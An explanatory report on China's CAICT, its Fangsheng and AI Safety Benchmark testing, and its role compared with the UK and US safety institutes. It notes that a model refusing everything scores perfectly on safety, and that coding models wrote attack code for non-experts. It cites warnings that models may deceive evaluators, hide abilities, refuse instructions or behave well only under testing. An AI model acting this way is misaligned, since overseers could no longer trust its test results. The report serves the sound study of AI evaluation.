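# CAICT's Fangsheng Benchmark and the International AI Safety Institutes

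## What is Fangsheng, and what is an AI safety institute?

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank and testing body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It tests large AI models, such as those behind chatbots, with a system called Fangsheng. One component, the AI Safety Benchmark, measures how models respond to harmful or sensitive questions. An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies advanced AI and tests it for risks. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in late 2023. China did not found one in the next year or so, and researchers abroad began looking for Chinese organisations that already did similar work.

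The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, ran one such search in 2024, and its paper *Chinese AISI Counterparts* named CAICT among the five most promising candidates. IAPS worked largely from Chinese-language announcements, many of them posts on the messaging platform WeChat, and from conversations with experts.

### CAICT and the industry alliance

CAICT is close to its ministry, MIIT. CAICT's experts often publish articles that set out the ministry's view of a technology, and they contribute to policy and legislation. CAICT has also tested other organisations' AI systems since 2018. The early programmes had little to do with safety. IAPS found that the "trustworthy AI" tests of 2021 mostly measured usefulness, such as the quality of machine translations. The tests were still popular, and a CAICT laboratory tested 107 products and services from more than 60 companies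 that year. By March 2024 CAICT had evaluated over 60 models from more than 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax.

CAICT also leads the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body that had more than 500 members by 2021, most of them large companies that do not specialise in AI. CAICT serves as the alliance's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is its secretary-general, according to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (Wang Miao 汪淼, 2025), a news report on an industry safety pledge. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, argued in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) that CAICT has kept its safety tests going partly because the alliance gets companies to participate.

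### Fangsheng and its safety component

Fangsheng takes its name from the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history. CAICT released it around the start of 2024 with Tianjin University, the State Key Laboratory for Cognitive Intelligence and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-funded research institute. IAPS traced the platform to an evaluation system that CAICT had released under different names, as version 1.0 in 2022 and version 2.0 in 2023, so Fangsheng appears to be the third version.

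Its scope runs from raw capability through the maturity of applications and services to safety, and safety is a small part of that. In CAICT's *人工智能模数共振体系研究报告（2026 年）* (2026), a report on fitting training data to models, "Fangsheng 3.0" consists of four elements: a set of indicators, test methods, test datasets and software tools. CAICT sorts the tests into five groups, covering basic attributes, general abilities, application abilities, industry abilities and "future advanced intelligence". None of the five carries a safety label. (This "3.0" may or may not be the third version that IAPS counted in 2024; CAICT could have restarted its numbering when it adopted the new name.)

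The AI Safety Benchmark began separately. CAICT and the alliance's safety governance committee published it in April 2024, and later that year IAPS described it as Fangsheng's safety component. Both names remain in use. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), a survey of the AI industry, uses Fangsheng scores to track how fast leading Chinese and foreign models are improving, and gives the AI Safety Benchmark its own framework diagram. A "Fangsheng result" in a press release is therefore more likely to be a capability score than a safety score.

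The benchmark draws on a pool of 400,000 Chinese-language questions across text, images and video. As of August 2024 CAICT grouped them under three headings:

- Social ethics, which takes in bias and discrimination, mental and physical health, insults and hatred, public order and morality, and "AI consciousness".
- Information leakage, meaning personal privacy and corporate secrets.
- "Bottom lines and red lines", meaning politically sensitive content and illegal content.

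The "AI consciousness" heading is the hardest to interpret from outside. It has two items, "anti-human inclinations" and a phrase that IAPS translated as "appeals for rights". In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a 2025 review of Chinese safety benchmarks, Ding translated what seems to be the same item as "appeal for power". The Chinese words for "rights" and "power" sound identical (*quánlì*) and differ by one character. CAICT's infographic contained two obvious typos of a similar kind, so IAPS could not rule out that CAICT had meant power-seeking. It chose "rights" because Chinese legal scholars use the same phrase for the idea of AI systems asking humans for rights. Even if that translation is right, it is unclear what a bad result would mean. CAICT might see it as a sign that the model has a hidden objective, or it might only worry that users would believe what they read.

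### The first safety round

In the first quarter of 2024, CAICT tested eight language models on the benchmark. Seven were Chinese: Qwen1.5, 360gpt-pro, ChatGLM3, BaiChuan, Sensechat-32K, AquilaChat2 and InternLM. The eighth was Llama 2, from the American company Meta. The models had between 6 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. AquilaChat2 came from BAAI, which had helped to publish Fangsheng.

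The testers used 7,343 questions, under 2% of the full pool, in 12 categories. According to IAPS, these were:

- personally identifiable information, corporate confidentiality and intellectual property;
- ethnic, religious and gender bias;
- pornographic content, violent content, and public order and morality;
- dangerous chemicals, psychological pressure and anti-human tendencies.

That is roughly 600 questions per category. The list omits several items from the wider benchmark, including politically sensitive content, insults and hatred, physical health and "appeals for rights", so the first round seems to have covered less than the benchmark's headings suggest.

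CAICT announced the results on 10 April 2024, and *First results from CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark* (Ding, 2024) covered them in English five days later. Readers could learn which eight models had taken part, including Llama 2 and Qwen, but CAICT did not disclose which score belonged to which model.

Each model received two scores. The responsibility score is the share of questions that the model answered accurately and appropriately. The safety score counts those answers too, and adds the questions that the model refused to answer:

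Responsibility score = good answers ÷ all questions

Safety score = (good answers + refusals) ÷ all questions

A hypothetical model is asked 1,000 questions. It answers 700 well, refuses 200 and answers 100 badly. Its responsibility score is 700 ÷ 1,000, or 70%, and its safety score is 900 ÷ 1,000, or 90%. The table compares this model (A) with two other hypothetical models.

| Invented model | Answered well | Refused | Answered badly | Responsibility score | Safety score |
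|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 200 | 100 | 70% | 90% |
| B | 900 | 0 | 100 | 90% | 90% |
| C | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 100% |

Model C refuses everything and gets a perfect safety score. Models A and B tie on safety, although B gives 200 more good answers. The safety score only measures how rarely a model answers badly, so a developer could raise it by making the model refuse more often.

The pair of scores is much more informative. The safety score minus the responsibility score is the refusal rate (20% for A, zero for B), and 100% minus the safety score is the rate of bad answers. Whether a refusal is a fault depends on the question. The testers presumably want a model to refuse to explain how to make a dangerous chemical, but refusing a fair question about religion is mostly unhelpful. An overall score counts both kinds of refusal together.

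### Why companies take part

CAICT invites companies to register for its tests, which are separate from the review required by law. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator and censor, must conduct that review before a company can offer a generative AI product to the public. Several experts told IAPS that commercial incentives are an important reason to take CAICT's tests, since a company can show its score to potential customers as proof of quality.

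The experts are unnamed, but the way CAICT runs its tests fits their account. For the 2026 safety evaluations, ChinAI wrote that companies register, CAICT tests their models in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results. Companies advertise CAICT certificates. In *联通“元景MaaS平台”获“先进级”认证*, Cui Shuang (崔爽, 2026) reported that a platform from the state-owned telecoms group China Unicom had earned the top grade in a CAICT test of service maturity. The test covered data development, model management, training, inference (running the trained model), application development and service management. It did not cover safety as a separate area, yet the article ends with the claim that the result verified the product's safety as well as its maturity. This is only one article, but it shows how easily a general certificate can be presented as evidence of safety.

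Anonymous safety scores don't seem to fit this motive, because nobody can advertise an unnamed score. CAICT may keep the scores anonymous to protect companies that do badly. Developers then risk little by entering a weak model, and CAICT can test models whose makers might otherwise stay away. This is a guess, and CAICT may have other reasons.

### What an AI safety institute does

There is no single agreed definition of an AI safety institute. IAPS borrowed one from Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest, who had studied the "first wave" of institutes in the UK, the US and Japan. On their account these are government-backed technical institutions that focus on the safety of advanced AI, and they have three core functions:

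- **Technical research and evaluation.** Safety evaluations are the speciality of these institutes. They try to establish whether an AI system has dangerous capabilities, a propensity to use them, or both.
- **Standards.** The institutes help to develop shared standards for the safety of AI systems.
- **Cooperation.** They work with companies and other bodies at home, and with their counterparts abroad.

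Observers disagree about which organisations count as AI safety institutes, for instance whether the European Union's AI Office does. IAPS set a fairly low bar for a Chinese "counterpart". An organisation had to perform at least one of the three functions, be part of the Chinese government or close to it, and show more than one sign of work on safety, such as several publications. Safety did not have to be its main business, so a body like CAICT, which spends most of its effort on other things, could qualify.

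Both original institutes changed their names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a much older and broader agency in the US Department of Commerce that writes technical standards and guidance. NIST is not a regulator, and companies generally choose whether to follow its AI guidance. UK AISI instead belongs to a policy ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

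The British change of name is almost invisible in Chinese, because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security" and a translator would naturally use it for both the old title and the new one. The same ambiguity affects everything CAICT publishes on the subject. CAICT uses the English name "AI Safety Benchmark", but IAPS and Ding often write "safety/security" when they translate its Chinese titles.

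The two meanings of *anquan*, safety and security, cover different concerns. IAPS cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who found that when the Chinese Communist Party called for AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", it was historically referring mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology, and only secondarily to whether a system might malfunction or cause harm. CAICT's benchmark has used *anquan* for both kinds of concern. The original version put politically sensitive material under "content security", and the name of the safety score uses the same word for safety. "Security score" would be an equally correct translation, so readers can tell which kind of *anquan* CAICT measured only by looking at the questions behind a score.

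## How does CAICT's testing compare with that of the UK and US institutes?

Analysts find that CAICT's testing programme has outlasted comparable Chinese efforts, but they often can't tell how good its tests are. Most of its published results also concern different risks from those the British and American institutes look for.

IAPS's *Chinese AISI Counterparts* gave the most favourable judgement. It recommended CAICT to foreign institutes as a partner, particularly on evaluations, and credited it with some work on all three institute functions. But IAPS was looking for bodies that do similar work to the institutes, so its recommendation is only weak evidence of the tests' quality.

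*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, credited CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI with substantial work on safety evaluations. All three belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which does no testing of its own. They test for outputs ranging from content that China considers harmful to its national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. The paper described the quality and nature of the evaluations as "sometimes unclear", but this remark covered all three organisations and did not single out CAICT. The paper's assessment is also not fully independent of the IAPS judgement, because Oliver Guest had helped to write the definition of an AI safety institute that IAPS used.

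Ding judged CAICT mainly on whether it kept its benchmark up to date. In mid-2025 he checked on three Chinese safety benchmarks and, in ChinAI, called CAICT's "the clear standout in terms of regular updates." The SuperCLUE group had last added models to its safety benchmark in January 2024, and Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University had not updated Flames since December 2023.

Ding also thought that the scope of CAICT's updates was shrinking, since the results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). He repeated the point in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, then withdrew it in ChinAI in March 2026 because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. The original claim seems overstated but had some basis, since Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, counted the coding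 tests and still concluded in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the results published in 2025 were narrower than the 2024 framework.

Concordia AI is the closest observer of CAICT's growing attention to frontier risks, meaning severe risks from the most capable AI. In March 2024, it joined CAICT in asking for examples of good practice in managing these risks. This collaboration could bias its assessments, although they include plenty of criticism.

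### What CAICT tests

The UK and US institutes test for dangerous capabilities, such as skill in offensive cyber operations or in biology that could be used to make weapons. According to a summary in AI Safety in China, CAICT found in a November 2025 safety report that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use overlapping methods but concentrate on different topics. Foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

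CAICT made much the same distinction in its January 2026 report on safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告（2025年）*. It described its own benchmark as a test of content safety, data safety and ethics. Its example of testing whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability was the work of METR, an American non-profit that evaluates models with Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. The report's passage on detecting deceptive models cites only foreign work, from Anthropic, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, OpenAI and others. CAICT's researchers clearly follow this field, so ignorance of frontier testing can't explain why they have published so little of it.

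CAICT's priorities help explain how its testing differs from that of the UK and US institutes. In the November report, CAICT ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated data leaks from chatbots in certain industries a medium priority because they are likely but not very severe. It rated loss of control over AI with general human-level abilities "medium-low", judging it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, though it still called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. This ranking depends heavily on the estimate of likelihood, and an evaluator who gave more weight to severity could put loss of control near the top. Concordia AI was more surprised that the report did not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, since CAICT's president had stressed their importance in public.

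CAICT has one substantial set of results on a frontier risk. In 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, two from DeepSeek and four from Zhipu, now called Z.ai. It announced ratings in July and released the full results in November. The testers looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. They asked the models to turn text into code, rewrite code and explain code.

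| CAICT's rating | Number of coding models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

In the misuse tests, non-experts obtained working attack code in about a third of attempts, and the models resisted only about half of the malicious requests to rewrite code.

This is the part of CAICT's work that most resembles British and American testing, but the numbers measure different things. CAICT's figure reflects whether a non-expert can get working attack code from a model. Refusals and botched answers both lower it, so a low score could mean good safeguards or a weak model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead measures skill, by recording how often models complete cyber tasks set at different levels of human expertise. Models now complete apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in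 early 2024.

CAISI separates ability from safeguards too. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a set of evaluations to compare a Chinese model with American ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release, and called its performance on safeguards and security "mixed". The comparison shows roughly how far GLM-5.2 trails American models. CAICT's four risk levels don't show that gap, but they do provide a simple verdict on safety, which a comparison of capabilities doesn't.

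### What version 2.0 added

CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 on 10 February 2026, after including a diagram of the framework in its January report. The earlier version covered content safety, adversarial safety (resistance to deliberate attacks) and application safety. AI Safety in China called the update the most comprehensive overhaul yet and listed three additions, only one of which has clearly led to published results.

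| Added in version 2.0 | What CAICT says it covers | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | Self-awareness, deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous domains | None reported by Concordia AI |
| Scenario safety | Particular sectors, such as energy, finance and transport | None reported by Concordia AI |
| Emerging applications | AI agents and the platforms that run them | On-device agents, first quarter of 2026 |

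The on-device agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's phone or computer) rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks, a weakness that a chatbot test would have missed.

The test categories that CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new framework, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test the rest. In ChinAI, Ding listed some of the announced categories, including the safety of coding models and AI smartphones, the trustworthiness of platforms for developing models, and the "autonomy rate" of AI coding. None of these is obviously a test for deception or loss of control, although the coding tests cover some cyber misuse.

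A newer round, reported in November, measured sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy or principle. TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026) gives the results for 26 models. The average rate was 9.4% and the highest was 25.5%. Fourteen models were above 10%, including six at 15% or more, and 11 were below 5%. At most one model was between 5% and 10%, so the average is a poor description of most models. The results look more like two groups, one fairly resistant to sycophancy and one more prone to it.

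Sycophancy matters for safety, but Concordia AI did not list it among the frontier risks for version 2.0. CAICT's best evidence on a frontier risk is still the coding test, which it ran before it had a frontier category.

### A second benchmark under the same ministry

In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another organisation under MIIT, began organising work on a safety benchmark for large models (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). Neither Chen nor Zhu Yumeng (朱雨蒙, 2026), in *大模型安全测评基准共建行动正式启动*, mentioned CAICT, but the centre was still recruiting partners at the time, so CAICT could have joined later.

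The centre plans to cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 specific risks in five categories. Its testers will combine human oversight with stress testing and fuzzing (feeding a system large numbers of unusual inputs to find failures). Much of this overlaps with CAICT's benchmark. The centre justified the project by saying that current frameworks don't meet the complex needs of safety governance. It didn't single out CAICT, but the AI Safety Benchmark is one of the most prominent of those frameworks, and the ministry apparently sees room for another. This makes it harder to treat CAICT's benchmark as the only official Chinese safety test.

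### Access before release

The American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 on safety research, testing and evaluation. The agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release. Access before release matters because the developer can still fix a problem or delay the launch.

There is little sign that CAICT has comparable access. Its coding test used open-source models, which anyone can download, so it needed no special arrangement. Companies that register for CAICT's other tests could in principle submit a model before launch, but ChinAI's account of the 2026 round doesn't mention any that did.

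CAISI had no advantage over CAICT in testing GLM-5.2. Z.ai released the model on 16 June, and CAISI published its assessment on 8 July. The contrast is therefore between how CAISI can test American models and how anyone tests Chinese ones.

Chinese developers rarely publish their own safety results before launching a model. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only nine had a published safety result for that specific model at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested many more in private, and CAICT may have seen some of that work, but outsiders can't check.

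### Disclosure of results

The most common complaint about CAICT's results is that they are anonymous. In the first round of 2024, CAICT published two scores without naming the model behind either. Ding found most of the results in the November 2025 report "intriguing" but still anonymised. For instance, one Chinese reasoning model's harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to manipulate it. ChinAI gives no baseline, so the rate could have tripled from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. Outsiders can't repeat the test to find out because they don't know which model was tested.

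CAICT sometimes names the model it tested. In a joint test with the technology company Ant Group, it reported that 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. CAICT treated this as a new type of content risk, because a model's reasoning can include content that doesn't appear in its final answer.

In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI is far more open than CAICT about whose model it tested. Customers can use the assessment to decide whether to adopt GLM-5.2, and the model's developer, Z.ai, can dispute it. UK AISI's 50% figure for apprentice-level tasks is an average across models, like CAICT's 9.4% for sycophancy, and neither helps anyone choose a model. However, UK AISI has released its testing platform, Inspect, for others to use.

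The anonymity of CAICT's results matters more because so few developers publish safety results for named models. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to a specific model for just 31 of the 857 releases, or 3.6%. Readers can't match an anonymised CAICT score to a model either, however good the test is. CAICT could easily fix this by naming the models whose developers agree, although that would also reveal something about the companies that declined.

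Even named scores would be hard to compare across organisations. CAICT acknowledged in its January 2026 report that testers have not agreed on methods, datasets or metrics. It was describing the industry in general, but the problem is greater when comparing testers in different countries.

### Mandate and effect on releases

All three organizations have official backing, but CAICT's mandate is much broader than those of the other two. UK AISI concentrates on what it regards as critical to national security and public safety.

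CAICT's tests are voluntary, so a poor result doesn't keep a product off the market. A poor result might embarrass a developer in private or lead it to fix something. But there is no public case of a company delaying or withdrawing a model because of one, and accounts of the coding test include no mention of consequences for the two high-risk models. Those models were already open-source, and a developer can't recall downloaded copies.

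CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 could not have influenced the release either, since it came afterwards. British and American testers have a better chance of affecting a launch when they see a model early. The UK institute's Frontier AI Safety Commitments improve that chance in principle, because signatories promise to complete specified tests before release. By CAICT's count, 20 developers had signed by September 2025. The Chinese industry alliance's own commitments have 22 signatories, and 18 companies reported on their practices in July 2025. These promises and self-reports don't show that a test result changed a decision in either system.

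Chinese officials may give outside testers a larger role. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, of a research academy for internet policy, described a system that combines companies' self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. CAICT would be an obvious third party, although the article doesn't mention it. Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the Cyberspace Administration, said in the same article that China still lacks routine specialist testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. If so, CAICT doesn't yet provide such testing routinely.

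### Standards: NIST, TC260 and CAICT

In the United States, AI standards and testing are closely linked through NIST, CAISI's parent agency. NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI, and has outlined a standard for testing and evaluating AI. In China, the closest equivalent to NIST on standards is TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, so IAPS recommended TC260 for discussions of standards and CAICT for evaluations.

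TC260's work is now more explicit about frontier risks than most of CAICT's published testing, though it wasn't always. IAPS noted that an early draft of TC260's technical standard for generative AI mentioned long-term risks such as deception and biological weapons, but the first draft of the more authoritative national version left them out. In September 2026 the committee published *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which warns that models may deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 added that such behaviour could undermine safety evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass most of CAICT's published tests.

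The committee drew up the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two contributors, a research academy for internet policy and the Cyberspace Administration's technical centre. CAICT answers to a different ministry, so China divides this work between two bureaucracies, while the United States has one agency for it.

CAICT also writes standards, and led 22 universities, institutes and companies in drafting one on managing AI risk. MIIT approved it in July 2026 and it took effect on 1 November. Under the standard, organisations that build or use AI must grade each risk as severe, high, medium or low, as Song (2026) explained in *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*. A small financial loss counts as low, while a shutdown of critical business or a leak of key data counts as severe. The standard also calls for audits that independently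 verify how a system behaves. Song listed NIST's framework among its foreign parallels, and under both, organisations manage their own risks. The "T" in the Chinese standard's number (YD/T 7173-2026) marks it as a recommended standard.

CAICT also has a role in TC260, which set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab leads the group, and CAICT's Wei Kai is one of four vice-chairs. At its first meeting, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring mutual recognition, under which countries would accept each other's test results. Wei's position gives CAICT a direct way to bring its testing experience into national standards. The group could also shape CAICT's testing if it writes a standard for testing deception or loss of control that CAICT has to apply.

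## What part does CAICT play in China's counterpart to the safety institutes?

CAICT is one of eight founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes. Membership has given CAICT a larger audience abroad, but there is little sign that it has changed what CAICT tests. CAICT still works with companies mainly through the industry alliance, AIIA.

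### The launch in Paris

In November 2024 the existing safety institutes held the first meeting of an international network in San Francisco. China was not among the network's ten members, although some Chinese experts attended as individuals. Part of the reason was probably that China had no institute to send, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), a Stanford University analysis.

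Several Chinese groups seem to have wanted to be China's counterpart to the safety institutes. In their Carnegie paper, Singer and colleagues described months of rumours, new institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that purported to represent a Chinese AISI. In a speech at the United Nations in September 2024, Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

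A body with that Chinese name made its debut on 11 February 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who advises China's State Council, introduced it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, as Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance reported in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) sorted the founding members into three types:

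- Universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- State-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- Government-affiliated think tanks: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

CAICT and CCID both belong to MIIT, so one ministry supplies two of the eight members. Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising choice because it had done little international work on AI policy. They suggested it might provide administrative support, or represent industrial development among members who care more about safety. The Beijing institute that Zeng directs is not on the list, though Zeng takes part through the Academy of Sciences.

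The Chinese name puts development before safety and ends in *wangluo* (网络), "network", where the English name has "Association". "Network" accurately describes eight institutions that keep their separate identities. Singer and colleagues thought the English version might put safety first to appeal to foreigners, while development stays first for the audience at home. "Association" may also avoid confusion with the international network that China had not joined.

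These explanations are plausible, but little can be inferred from the English name, which was not settled. Tsinghua's report on the launch has "Development and Safety" in its headline and "Safety and Development" in its last paragraph. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who promoted the body in Paris, called it a "Network" in an English-language article.

### A coalition with few resources

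In their Carnegie paper, Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad. Many observers had expected a different role. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leadership had called for a system to supervise AI safety, which could have meant a national body that tests frontier models. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025), their later article in AI Frontiers, described CnAISDA as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system."

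The coalition means the government doesn't have to choose between institutions with competing claims to expertise. Canada, France and India also spread the role across existing organisations, whereas the UK and the US created new ones. The arrangement probably suits CAICT, which keeps control of its own tests instead of handing them to a central institute. But it gives CAICT no authority over the other members that test models.

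In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues could find no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA, and its website existed only in English. The UK institute started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's members have their own staff and money, so this comparison understates China's spending on this work, but it does show that CnAISDA could not have run a testing programme itself.

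CnAISDA's tie to the government was also unclear. Fu Ying wrote that it had government support, but no official had confirmed this. Singer and colleagues guessed that the sponsor might be the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs an NDRC centre, said publicly that the institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government." Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a review of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, called this the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's statement makes the guess about the NDRC somewhat more likely to be right, but he did not say what the support consisted of. The NDRC is not the ministry that oversees CAICT, so Huo has no obvious say over CAICT's tests.

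Little of this had visibly changed by the second half of 2026. AI Frontiers still found no dedicated staff or budget in October 2025. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, CnAISDA organised a closed-door evening on evaluation, standards and cooperation for more than 70 participants, including members of British and American delegations. In its account of the evening, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance listed the same eight members as at the launch. It wrote that CnAISDA would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", but attributed the new evaluation work to a Tsinghua team and reported no tests by CnAISDA.

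Paul Triolo of the Asia Society was more positive about the arrangement. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), he argued that foreigners looking for a single Chinese institute may have asked the wrong question, because Beijing was assembling a distributed network of specialists. This is a fair point about expertise, but such a network can still lack access to models. He found little public evidence that even Shanghai AI Lab, perhaps the country's most technically capable evaluator, had legal authority to demand access to other companies' models before release.

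### CAICT's place among the members

Tsinghua is the hub of the network. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at the university, as are several of its most prominent figures, including Xue and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and BAAI brought the most experience in testing models.

Shanghai AI Lab has since moved ahead of CAICT on frontier risks. In July 2025 it published, with Concordia AI's help, an evaluation of 18 models for warning signs in areas such as biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. CAICT did not add a frontier category to its benchmark until February 2026. Triolo grouped CAICT with TC260 as a standards body and described Shanghai AI Lab as the engineering-focused evaluator. That description understates CAICT's testing programme, but a foreign visitor to the 2026 conference may have seen the two organisations the same way.

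Three people connect CAICT with CnAISDA in public accounts. The first was Wei Liang, a CAICT vice president, who spoke at the Paris launch. DigiChina saw the name on the speaker list and suggested that Wei Liang might have a leading role, but stressed that this was speculation. The speech presented CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark and the industry's safety commitments to a foreign audience as examples of Chinese industry taking the initiative.

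By October 2025, the leader from CAICT listed on CnAISDA's website was Wei Kai, who is also a vice-chair of TC260's AI safety working group. It isn't clear that Wei Kai replaced Wei Liang, because Wei Liang's name comes from an account of speakers at an event, not from the website. But Wei Kai is the more useful contact for anyone interested in testing, because Wei Kai also leads AIIA's general group and presents the alliance's annual report.

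CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, spoke at the World AI Conference's first plenary session on safety, which CnAISDA hosted on 26 July 2025. He called AI's rapid development a "double-edged sword" and warned that people could misuse advanced AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Concordia AI considered this significant because of CAICT's role in testing, policy advice and standards. The speech is good evidence that CAICT's leadership takes these risks seriously, but weaker evidence about what its testers work on, since CAICT's safety report that November left these risks out.

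CAICT was much less visible at the closed-door evening in July 2026. The subject was close to CAICT's speciality, but every speaker Tsinghua's institute named came from Tsinghua or Shanghai AI Lab. CAICT staff may have been in the audience.

### The industry alliance and its safety commitments

CAICT can separately exert influence within China through AIIA, which is far larger than CnAISDA. The alliance had 1,439 member organisations and 45 working groups by February 2026, according to SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026), a report from a European standards project. Yu's goals for the alliance that year included a national testing and validation platform and stronger industry self-discipline.

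The best-known example of this self-discipline is a set of safety commitments that AIIA released on 24 December 2024. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu. CAICT led a revision that CnAISDA's members launched at the July 2025 plenary, and Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity site, republished the full text. Signatories promise to:

1. set up a safety team with a named leader, and manage risks throughout a model's life;
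2. test models with simulated attacks ("red-teaming") before releasing or updating them;
3. protect training data, business secrets and users' privacy;
4. monitor and attack-test the hardware and software that their AI runs on;
5. disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their possible risks;
6. research frontier safety, and guard against misuse in high-risk situations;
7. take part in international exchanges on AI safety, and help the public to understand AI.

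The July 2025 version added a seventh promise and broadened the sixth. The new sixth promise covers misuse in "frontier fields" but doesn't define them, and it no longer mentions AI agents or robots.

The second promise is closest to CAICT's own work, and it is fairly weak. A signatory can use its own testers. It doesn't have to submit the model to CAICT, publish the results or delay a release if the model does badly. The companies also define their own "realistic" risk baselines. At the Paris launch, CnAISDA had called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic risks, but the commitments its members issued five months later contain none. The international commitments developers made in Seoul in 2024 put more emphasis on such thresholds, though AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled those commitments.

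Nobody independent checks whether companies keep the Chinese commitments, and there is no penalty for breaking them, but CAICT does follow up. It asked signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for evaluation. It then published summaries of 43 common practices, which the companies had reported themselves. Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to reveal much about any one company.

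CAICT said in July 2025 that it would use "test verification" to put the commitments into practice. It already has suitable tests. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu had all signed the commitments by the time CAICT rated their coding models, and those ratings are the nearest thing to a public check on signatories. But ChinAI's account of the ratings doesn't connect them to the commitments, and anonymous scores would not let the public check individual signatories.

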